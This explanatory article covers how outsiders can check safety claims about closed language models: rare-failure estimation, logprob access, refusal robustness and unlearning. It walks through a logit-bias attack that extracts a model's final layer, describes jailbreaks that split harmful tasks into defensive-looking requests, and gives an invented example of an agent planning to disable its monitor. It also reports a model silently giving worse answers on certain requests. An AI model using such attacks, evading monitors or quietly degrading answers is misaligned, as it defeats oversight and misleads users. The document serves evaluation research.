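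To make the altered model, Angell and colleagues took the average difference between the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the model's internal state during generation. If the altered model strays too far from the original, a few samples with huge weights dominate the estimate. They therefore blended its token probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples.

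The comparison with plain sampling supports the method only over a limited range. It used 10,000 plain samples per request, and by the rule of three, 10,000 clean answers can't distinguish a rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and plain sampling can't confirm them. The estimate will also usually be too low if the altered model almost never produces one of the kinds of harmful answer that the real model gives, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error.

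The main obstacle for outsiders is access. The procedure needs the weights to build the altered model, and the real model's probability for every sampled answer. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only the ability to write the start of the model's answer and read its output probabilities. If an API returns such probabilities, a tester can sometimes read the chance of a particular rare output directly. Deeper access can therefore replace some queries, and Goyal and colleagues have tried to measure how many.

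### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead use a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment, even when no prompt in the test reliably produces one. They start with the elicitation probability of each prompt, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts in a test have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have larger ones. The researchers then forecast how high the largest will be among, say, a hundred times as many prompts.

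The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score ψ or more.
4. Extend the line to a larger *n*, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

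On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Say the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 0.001. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. A user would need about 50 tries with that prompt to get the harmful answer, compared with about a thousand for the worst prompt in a test of 1,000.

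The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the theory allows three types of tail, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They tested the assumption with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a model look ready for release when it is not.

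Still, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were somewhat better for the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would match a specified harmful text. From 1,000 prompts, they missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to judge whether trouble is likely at scale, but not to determine whether a rate is just above or below a limit.

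Most of these experiments read the probability of a fixed harmful sentence straight from the model. An API customer without token probabilities would have to estimate elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 answers per prompt and counting those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. At the prices above, 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $2,200, which many research groups could afford. With a very safe model, however, fewer than ten prompts may yield any failure, which leaves the tester too few scores to fit the line. The tester must then sample more, as Jones and colleagues had to do for some substances.

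The assumption most likely to fail is that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and users find new applications as models improve. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing the test from its own recent traffic, which outsiders can't do. The trend that the forecast extrapolates may also change at larger scales. A backdoor triggered by one prompt in a billion would not show up in the ten highest scores of an ordinary test, so the forecast would miss it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but a forecast that far from a thousand prompts would have to span six orders of magnitude.

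Angell and colleagues later combined their own estimates with extreme value theory and accurately predicted the worst case among unseen prompts. But their test was easier. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the starting set, and they split paraphrases at random, so both sets contained versions of the same questions.

### Accounts, terms of service and legal protection

Anthropic says that its rate limits reduce misuse, manage capacity and share resources fairly among users, and that low starting limits for new customers help prevent fraud. OpenAI, like Anthropic, moves customers up a tier as their total purchases grow. According to Goyal and colleagues, someone with only API access can work out characteristics of the model, extract training data, train a rival model on its answers and develop jailbreaks. Anthropic says it uses filters on Fable 5.2 because the model has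 enough knowledge of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to help with large cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons.

These are serious reasons, but a thorough safety test can look just like abuse. A researcher who sends 100,000 requests for dangerous instructions produces much the same log as an attacker. Anthropic by default retains Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it could notice such a test. Testers who study misuse run a considerable risk of a ban, much higher than those who send ordinary questions, and this probably affects which claims outsiders choose to check. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes, but they would then no longer be testing the product that the public uses.

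*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action if they tested models or published what they found. None of the seven developers the team assessed offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In a talk of the same name, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that people without connections at the leading laboratories worried most. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had an adequate appeals process in 2024, and recommended a fast track for researchers.

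A safe harbour is a company's advance promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Security researchers in the United States have had something similar from the government since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would stop charging them under the main federal anti-hacking law. An executive at HackerOne, which runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In January 2026 HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it also promise to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026).

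The new safe harbour expressly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. However, it applies only if a company opts in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies to new programmes by default. Adopting the new safe harbour doesn't widen the list of systems that a company allows people to test, and a promise not to sue doesn't necessarily restore a suspended researcher's account.

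At the launch, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside testing more tightly. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, and runs a separate programme that safety researchers can apply to. Anthropic's disclosure policy tells security researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to notify the company before they publish. That rule is sensible for a software flaw, because one demonstration proves it exists. If the rule were applied to a model's behaviour, testers would have to stop at the first failure and could not measure the failure rate.

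Researchers have also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids circumventing technical locks on protected works. In 2024 the government refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI. The Register of Copyrights reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy counted the decision as a partial win because it clarified that common testing techniques don't break that law. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next three-yearly review of exemptions in June and issued its proposed rule on 28 October. By the Register's reasoning, even a new exemption would leave companies free to close researchers' accounts.

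Developers could help with the cost by giving researchers credits. Some already subsidised API access in 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that all developers do so, but warned that companies which choose the recipients can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses little commercial threat. The credits would have to be large to help with rare failures. A grant of $1,000 would pay for about 46,000 of the short queries priced above, which is only enough to support a claim that the model fails less than once in 15,000 queries.

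## What token probabilities add to text

A tester who reads only text has to wait for a rare failure to turn up. With access to the model's token probabilities, the tester can write out a particular failure and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, even if it never appears in a sample.

The formula that turns logits into probabilities, known as softmax, depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while a token whose logit is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times less likely at a temperature of 1. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

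P(*x*₁ … *xₙ* | prompt) = ∏ₜ P(*xₜ* | prompt, *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁)

APIs return logprobs, which the tester adds up instead of multiplying.

Suppose a developer says that its coding agent doesn't plan to evade oversight. A tester gives the agent a task, asks for its plan and wants to know how likely the answer is to begin "I will disable the monitor first". If each word is one token, the model might assign these (invented) values:

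| Token | Probability after the earlier tokens | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| will | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| disable | 0.00001 | −11.51 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| monitor | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| first | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Whole string | 0.000000001 | −20.72 |

The string has a probability of one in a billion. For a 95% chance of seeing it once, a tester would need about three billion samples, which would cost about $65 million at the Fable 5.2 prices and answer lengths used above. But when a model processes supplied text, it computes the next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass, so one pass over the prompt and the string yields all six numbers. If Anthropic sold this service at its input price, scoring 200 tokens would cost less than a fifth of a cent.

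The scores also show that the string is rare because the word "disable" is unlikely. Two answers in a hundred begin "I will". If another prompt raised the probability of "disable" to 0.01, the whole string would have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

A non-zero score alone doesn't show a dangerous tendency, though, because the softmax gives every possible string some probability. The score also covers only one wording, so it is a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. If 10,000 similar sentences each had a probability of one in a billion, the agent would announce this plan once in 100,000 answers on average.

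It also doesn't always describe the system that customers use. Many providers use a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before the software draws one. At a top-p of 0.98, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 98%, so it would almost certainly discard "disable" and customers would never see the string. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user suspects that OpenAI fixes top-p at 0.98 for some models.

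### Scoring text that the tester supplies

Most APIs that return probabilities don't allow this calculation. They return logprobs only for the tokens the model generated and a few likely alternatives to each. The tester could ask the model to continue from "I will", but if "disable" had a probability of 0.00001, it would probably not be among the top 20 tokens, and the tester would learn only that it was no more likely than the twentieth.

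Customers of OpenAI's API could once get a log probability for every token in a text they supplied. They did this by combining logprobs with the echo option, which returned the prompt together with the output. OpenAI removed this combination in 2023, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

Some APIs leave a slower route through logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit. Let *R* be the most likely token and *i* the one that the tester wants to score. The tester adds a bias *B* large enough to bring *i* into the visible list, reads the logprobs *y* of both tokens and computes

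*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

An ordinary call gives the true logprob of *R*, and the difference gives the logprob of *i*. The tester has to repeat this for each token in the string, and the API must let the model continue from a partly written answer. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits very precisely this way. They also recovered them without any logprobs, by adjusting the biases and watching which token came out. Their best version of that method took 3.7 queries per logit.

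### Tests that use the scores

The simplest use of token probabilities is to measure a model's confidence. A tester who can only sample answers needs about 10,000 of them to tell whether a model says "yes" with a probability of 0.51 or 0.53, while one logprob gives the probability directly. Companies use this in products too. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and lost logprobs asked for another way to score confidence. A logprob shows how strongly the model prefers an answer, but the tester still has to check how often such answers are right, using questions with known answers.

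Logprobs also make it easier to detect drift, an unannounced change in the model behind an API. If an update lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.9, most answers will still be "yes", but the logprob moves from −0.01 to −0.11. A tester can look for such shifts by scoring a fixed set of prompts every week, but must first measure how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

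Memorised text stands out because token probabilities multiply. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.98, the whole passage has a probability of about 36%. At 0.3 per token, which would be unremarkable for new prose, the passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. A tester who has the passage can see this difference even if the developer has trained the model not to recite the passage. Membership inference, which tries to determine from such scores whether a text was in the training data, is harder because a model can predict some texts well without having been trained on them.

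Outsiders can test for residual knowledge by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect answers. Model B, which learned virology and now hides it, may answer "I don't know" 99.9% of the time. But if the correct answer is 100 times as likely as equally plausible wrong answers, and this pattern holds over many questions, the model probably knows more than its text suggests. The absence of this pattern is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since a developer could also train it to even out these small probabilities.

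Even a short list of token probabilities can reveal information that the model's answer doesn't. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict attributes of the input that the model hadn't been asked about. The classifiers did better than chance with as few as 100 examples, though less well than with fuller access. Because these attributes were in the input, the result doesn't establish that the same method would find knowledge left over from training. Researchers have also used logprobs to look for signs of lying.

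### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes a chain of thought, the probability of its answer depends on what that chain contains. To get the overall probability of an answer *a*, a tester has to average over every chain *c* that the model might write:

P(*a* | prompt) = Σ_c P(*c* | prompt) × P(*a* | prompt, *c*)

A scoring pass gives only the last factor for a single chain. The tester can sample some chains, score the answer after each and average the scores. This works well if most chains lead to similar scores.

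Scoring a test string after sampled reasoning chains works badly for rare failures that start in the reasoning. Suppose one chain in a million ends in a plan to disable the monitor, and the model then produces the test string with a probability of one in a thousand. After all other chains, the probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The true overall probability is one in a billion, but a tester who scores the string after 1,000 chains will almost certainly miss the rare one and report 10⁻¹⁵, which is a million times too low. The tester needs three million chains for a 95% chance of including the rare kind at least once. That is a thousand times fewer than plain sampling would take, but at 5,000 tokens per chain it would still cost more than $600,000 at Fable 5.2's prices.

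An ordinary customer can't even do this, because providers usually show at most a summary of the chain and don't let the customer supply one. Providers could still return logprobs for the visible answer, but these would often be close to 0 (a probability close to 1) because the chain has already settled the answer. If nine chains in ten conclude "yes" and the tenth concludes "no", each answer may have a probability of 0.99 once its chain is finished, so the customer would have to sample repeatedly to find the nine-to-one split.

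Some models let customers turn reasoning off, which makes the calculation simple again. But the scores then describe the model without reasoning, which may behave differently from the version most people use for difficult tasks.

### The extraction attacks of 2024

The best-documented reason for restricting these features is that they can give away part of the model. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed how in 2024:

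1. A model's last layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. *h*, the hidden dimension, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens.
2. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns, however long the list is.
3. The attacker uses logit bias to recover full lists of logits for many random prompts.
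4. Once there are more than *h* lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. A standard matrix calculation finds the point at which this begins, and so reveals *h*.
5. The same calculation yields *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation.

The team found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older models ada and babbage, and extracted both final layers for under $20. It also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the team not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues, who had discovered the same leak independently, published an estimate of about 4,096.

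Carlini and colleagues had warned the affected companies in advance, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack recovers only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the next and no immediate practical consequences. It also depends on logit bias. Their proposed defences included removing that setting or forbidding its use together with logprobs, and either change would still give testers ordinary logprobs.

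The case for withdrawing logprobs entirely therefore needs other support. Finlayson and colleagues mention two further risks. Full probabilities help rivals train a copy of a model, and they can help an attacker reconstruct a hidden prompt. The second risk also affects customers, because a system prompt may contain their confidential instructions.

Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless urged providers to treat the leak as a feature. The set of outputs that the last layer allows works as a signature of the model. If a provider changes only the system prompt, the probabilities change but still fit the signature, whereas retraining the last layer changes the signature. An outsider could use this to check which model an API is serving. A determined provider could fool the check by adding dummy dimensions to the last layer, a defence that Carlini and colleagues describe. They used it to make GPT-2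 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, look like a model with 1,024.

### Access in late 2026

By late 2026, the three largest developers of closed models gave outsiders access to few token probabilities. Anthropic lets customers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, but this interface ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. It returns no error message, so a tester's script would run normally and receive only text. Anthropic refers customers to its native API for some other missing features, such as guaranteed output formats, but offers no such alternative for logprobs.

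Google added logprobs to Gemini and then withdrew them from its 3.X models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 also returned them at first, but users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests had begun to fail. J_Kvt then asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available in October.

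OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra doesn't support logprobs, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so those three may still return logprobs with reasoning off.

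A documented setting doesn't always work. When users tested the GPT-5 series with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini then failed on the same request.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the restrictions. The extraction attacks explain the 2024 changes, but it is only a guess that they also explain the 2026 changes. For reasoning models, the companies may also want to protect the hidden chain of thought, or may see little demand for probabilities that describe only the final step.

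OpenAI is also retiring the older models that made this kind of testing easy. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, as the replacement for all four.

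## Claims that a model reliably refuses

Anyone with an account can send a closed model a request that the developer's rules forbid and read the reply, so refusals are among the easiest safety behaviours for outsiders to test. A developer who says a model "reliably refuses" is making a claim about refusal robustness, which is how consistently the model still refuses when people reword, disguise or keep repeating such requests. In practice the phrase covers four claims, and outsiders can test some much better than others.

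### Four claims behind one phrase

The narrowest claim is that the model refuses a fixed set of prompts. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing an exploit or evading defences. Anthropic reports that Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. An API customer can repeat such a test if the prompts are public, or write a similar set. The result holds only for the prompts tested, and sampling one answer to each may miss failures that repeated sampling would find. If the prompts are public, the developer may also have trained the model on them.

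A much stronger claim is that the model refuses even when determined, skilled attackers adapt to every refusal. A customer can refute this with one successful attack but can never verify it. The customer can still record how much effort an attack took, at some risk of losing the account.

Some developers claim only that the served system blocks harmful output, whatever the model itself would have written. Customers test this claim with every request, because each reply has passed through the whole system. But they can't measure how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

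Finally, a developer may claim to notice misuse afterwards and act on it. Anthropic lists such offline monitoring among Fable's safeguards. Customers can hardly test it. A ban suggests that the developer noticed something, but if there is no ban, the monitoring could have missed the misuse, or staff could have seen it and thought it harmless. A proper test would need the developer's cooperation. Evaluators could stage misuse without telling the monitoring team when, then compare their records with the team's alerts.

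### Which layer stopped the request

Let *c* be the probability that the model would comply with a forbidden request, and *m* the probability that the filters would then miss the harmful answer. The customer receives a harmful answer with probability

*c* × *m*

If 3,000 randomly drawn requests produce no harmful answer, the rule of three supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate at which harmful answers reach users, which is the model's compliance rate multiplied by the filters' miss rate. That bound is consistent with a model that always complies but sits behind filters that miss one harmful answer in a thousand, and with a model that complies once in a thousand times and has no filters. The two systems look the same to a customer but would behave very differently if the developer loosened the filters or a thief copied the weights.

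Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic builds on the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, is a current example. If a customer asks it for something forbidden in cybersecurity or biology and gets a polite refusal, Fable may have declined because of its training, or a filter may have stopped the request and passed it to an older Claude model, which wrote the refusal. The filter may combine a probe of the model's internals with a separate classifier. In earlier research, Anthropic found that each appeared to catch things the other missed.

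Notices to users help a little. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it would tell users whenever its classifiers had handed their request to another model. Such a notice shows that a classifier flagged the request, but not what Fable would have written. If the notices are complete, a refusal without one probably came from Fable itself. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they were incomplete at first: Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to requests about training frontier models until a backlash led Anthropic to switch to a visible downgrade. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the Mythos-class model or a weaker one under the same name.

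An organisation with access to both versions could send them the same request. If Mythos complied and Fable didn't, Fable's additional safeguards would probably be the reason. If both refused, the cause would remain unclear. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos's safeguards are more permissive than Fable's, but they may still have blocked the request.

A system's operator can test its refusals better than outsiders can. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a continuous contest in which red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to defeat an AI agent protected by two filters, one for prompts and one for responses. The organisers attribute each successful attack to the filter that should have caught it, and use the successful attacks to retrain the filters.

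Knowing which layer produced a refusal also helps a tester judge how long a result will stay valid. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to allow more harmless questions. Anyone who had measured Fable's refusals in biology would have had to repeat the test, even though the underlying model was the same.

### Government tests and public contests

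The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. In its own trends report, UK AISI describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute's testers still found jailbreaks for every system they tested.

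The effort needed to jailbreak a model depended heavily on the subject. Davies said that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. A general claim that this model was hard to jailbreak would have been badly misleading, because it was true only of the biological category. Davies attributed the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably more robust, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

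Public competitions use many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents built on 22 leading models to violate specified policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model repeatedly failed on every type of violation the organisers had chosen. Someone could therefore accurately report either that about 97% of attacks failed or that no model reliably refused any type of violation.

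The researchers then reran a selection of the attacks. Models committed 20% to 60% of the targeted violations with a single query, and most approached 100% with ten. The attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition, so the fact that a model had never faced these attackers is little evidence that it would resist their attacks.

Results from a smaller contest suggest that layered defences can make a model harder to break. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. It had 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several defences in sequence. Manipulating a model's output was somewhat easier than extracting protected data, with success rates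 of about 82.5% and 74.6%. These were contest puzzles, so the percentages don't apply to any commercial model.

The published results for Fable itself look much stronger. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the testers found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though a real attacker could also use other models and tools.

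### What counts as a successful attack

Trajectory Labs nevertheless reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed all the requests. In one case, the testers got Fable to find and patch a vulnerability. In the other ten, they split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Judging each request separately therefore gives zero breaks, but judging the answers together may give more. Anthropic's reading is defensible, since blocking every such request would stop a lot of ordinary security work, but the company both wrote the policy and applied it to the results.

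The same attacks can have different success rates depending on how graders score the answers. Suppose 100 attacks produce 10 complete harmful answers, 20 partial ones and 70 refusals. The success rate is 10% if only complete answers count and 30% if partial ones count too. If an expert finds that half of the complete answers contain errors that make them useless, the stricter figure falls to 5%. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports using language models to grade answers on a scale of this kind. For attacks on agents, it uses an exact check instead. The organisers plant secrets in the agent's environment, and an attack succeeds only if one of them leaks. The results of such checks are hard to dispute, but the checks work only for harms that leave a definite sign.

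The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 centred on how useful the model's output was once its safeguards had been bypassed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had set Fable's filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the bypass only let through requests within that margin.

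Whether the safeguards failed depends on what they were claimed to do. The claim that Fable blocks this kind of request was false, but the claim that it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere may well have been true of the reported cases. Outsiders with access to the weaker models could check the second claim if they had the prompts. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and the fix made Fable flag more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic gives no figures from those tests.

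Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak causes a hypothetical model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same model behavior would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it makes severity harder for outsiders to check, because they have to agree on what other tools can do as well as on what the model did.

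Outsiders sometimes can't establish which model produced the outputs presented as evidence of a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass, which Anthropic disputed in a statement to SecurityWeek. The company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained public information, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Readers could check whether the information was public, but they couldn't independently check which model produced the outputs.

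### Hours of failed attack

If a team had the same chance of success in every hour, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak would support the claim that it needs at least 25 hours on average to find one. The same calculation for the bug bounty gives over 300 hours. Neither number is very reliable, because attackers learn as they go and differ greatly in skill. Suppose a jailbreak takes one expert 40 hours of continuous work. A bounty in which 100 people spend 10 hours each adds up to 1,000 hours but may never come close to finding it.

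Fable 5's tests show how little the total hours of testing reveal. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. Making progress falls short of finding a jailbreak, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks. Still, UK AISI's testers had plenty of practice, having found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, in earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks.

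A failed attack is evidence about what attackers with similar skill, time, tools and information can do. It is much weaker evidence about better attackers, and new tools can quickly make an old result obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours human testers had already spent without success did not show what someone with that technique could do.

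Keeping the attacker the same at least makes models comparable. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a helpful-only language model plays the attacker. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point and try again. An automated check determines whether it achieved its goal, such as encrypting the files in a test directory. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some tasks and upgraded one of its graders since its previous report, so it reran the older models instead of reusing their scores. The comparison between those models is fair, but a human expert might do better than this attacker against all of them.

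### Cost to attackers as the measure

Developers can reply that models shouldn't be judged by whether they resist every possible attack. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, even though the testers succeeded both times. Most people who would spend 10 minutes trying to misuse a model won't spend 7 hours on it, and many don't have the skill.

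"The model takes effort to jailbreak" is a better claim than "the model refuses", partly because outsiders can test it. They can report how long an attack took, what it cost and how experienced the attackers were. But seven hours of expert work wouldn't deter a well-funded group, and Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get round its safeguards. Even if a jailbreak takes hours to find, once somebody publishes a working technique, the next attacker may need only minutes. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by scoring the effort of using a technique separately from the difficulty of obtaining it.

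The argument also relies on monitoring, the safeguard that outsiders can test least. Having to spend 7 hours finding a jailbreak may well deter attackers if the developer stops it an hour after its first use, but 7 hours is little work for a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for six months. Outside testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, but only the developer's records would show how long it had been in use before anyone noticed. The events of June provide little evidence of how well monitoring works, because an outside report drew attention to the bypass and Fable 5 was offline for most of the time Anthropic spent on the fix.

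## Claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge

A refusal can hide how much a model knows. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI also trained a version to comply with such requests and to do better at biology, and that version beat the human expert baseline on the same questions. METR (2025), which reviewed the tests before the release, had urged OpenAI to specify which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability.

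OpenAI could separate the two because it could retrain the model. A customer who gets no useful answer from a closed model usually can't tell which of four different states is the reason.

| State | What the developer did | Is the knowledge still in the model? | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Trained the model to decline, or put filters around it | Yes | A jailbreak, or training that removes the refusals |
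| Unlearned | Trained a finished model further so that it stops giving the answers | Often, in suppressed form | With some methods, an unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning |
| Never taught | Removed the material from the training data | Only what the filter missed or what follows from other material | Teaching the model the material, or supplying it in the prompt |
| Module removed | Confined the material to a separate part of the network, then took that part out | Little, if the separation worked | Putting the module back |

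A developer can both filter a subject out of a model's training data and train the model to refuse questions about it. Outsiders then cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge.

### The model that never learned the material

Unlearning aims to make a model behave, on the chosen material, like one that never trained on it, while keeping its other abilities. The same standard works for filtering and for removable modules. Let *M* be the model in question and *M₀* a model trained in the same way but without the material. If *S*(*M*, *a*) is the score that *M* reaches when a tester uses method *a* to draw out answers, removal has succeeded if

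*S*(*M*, *a*) ≈ *S*(*M₀*, *a*)

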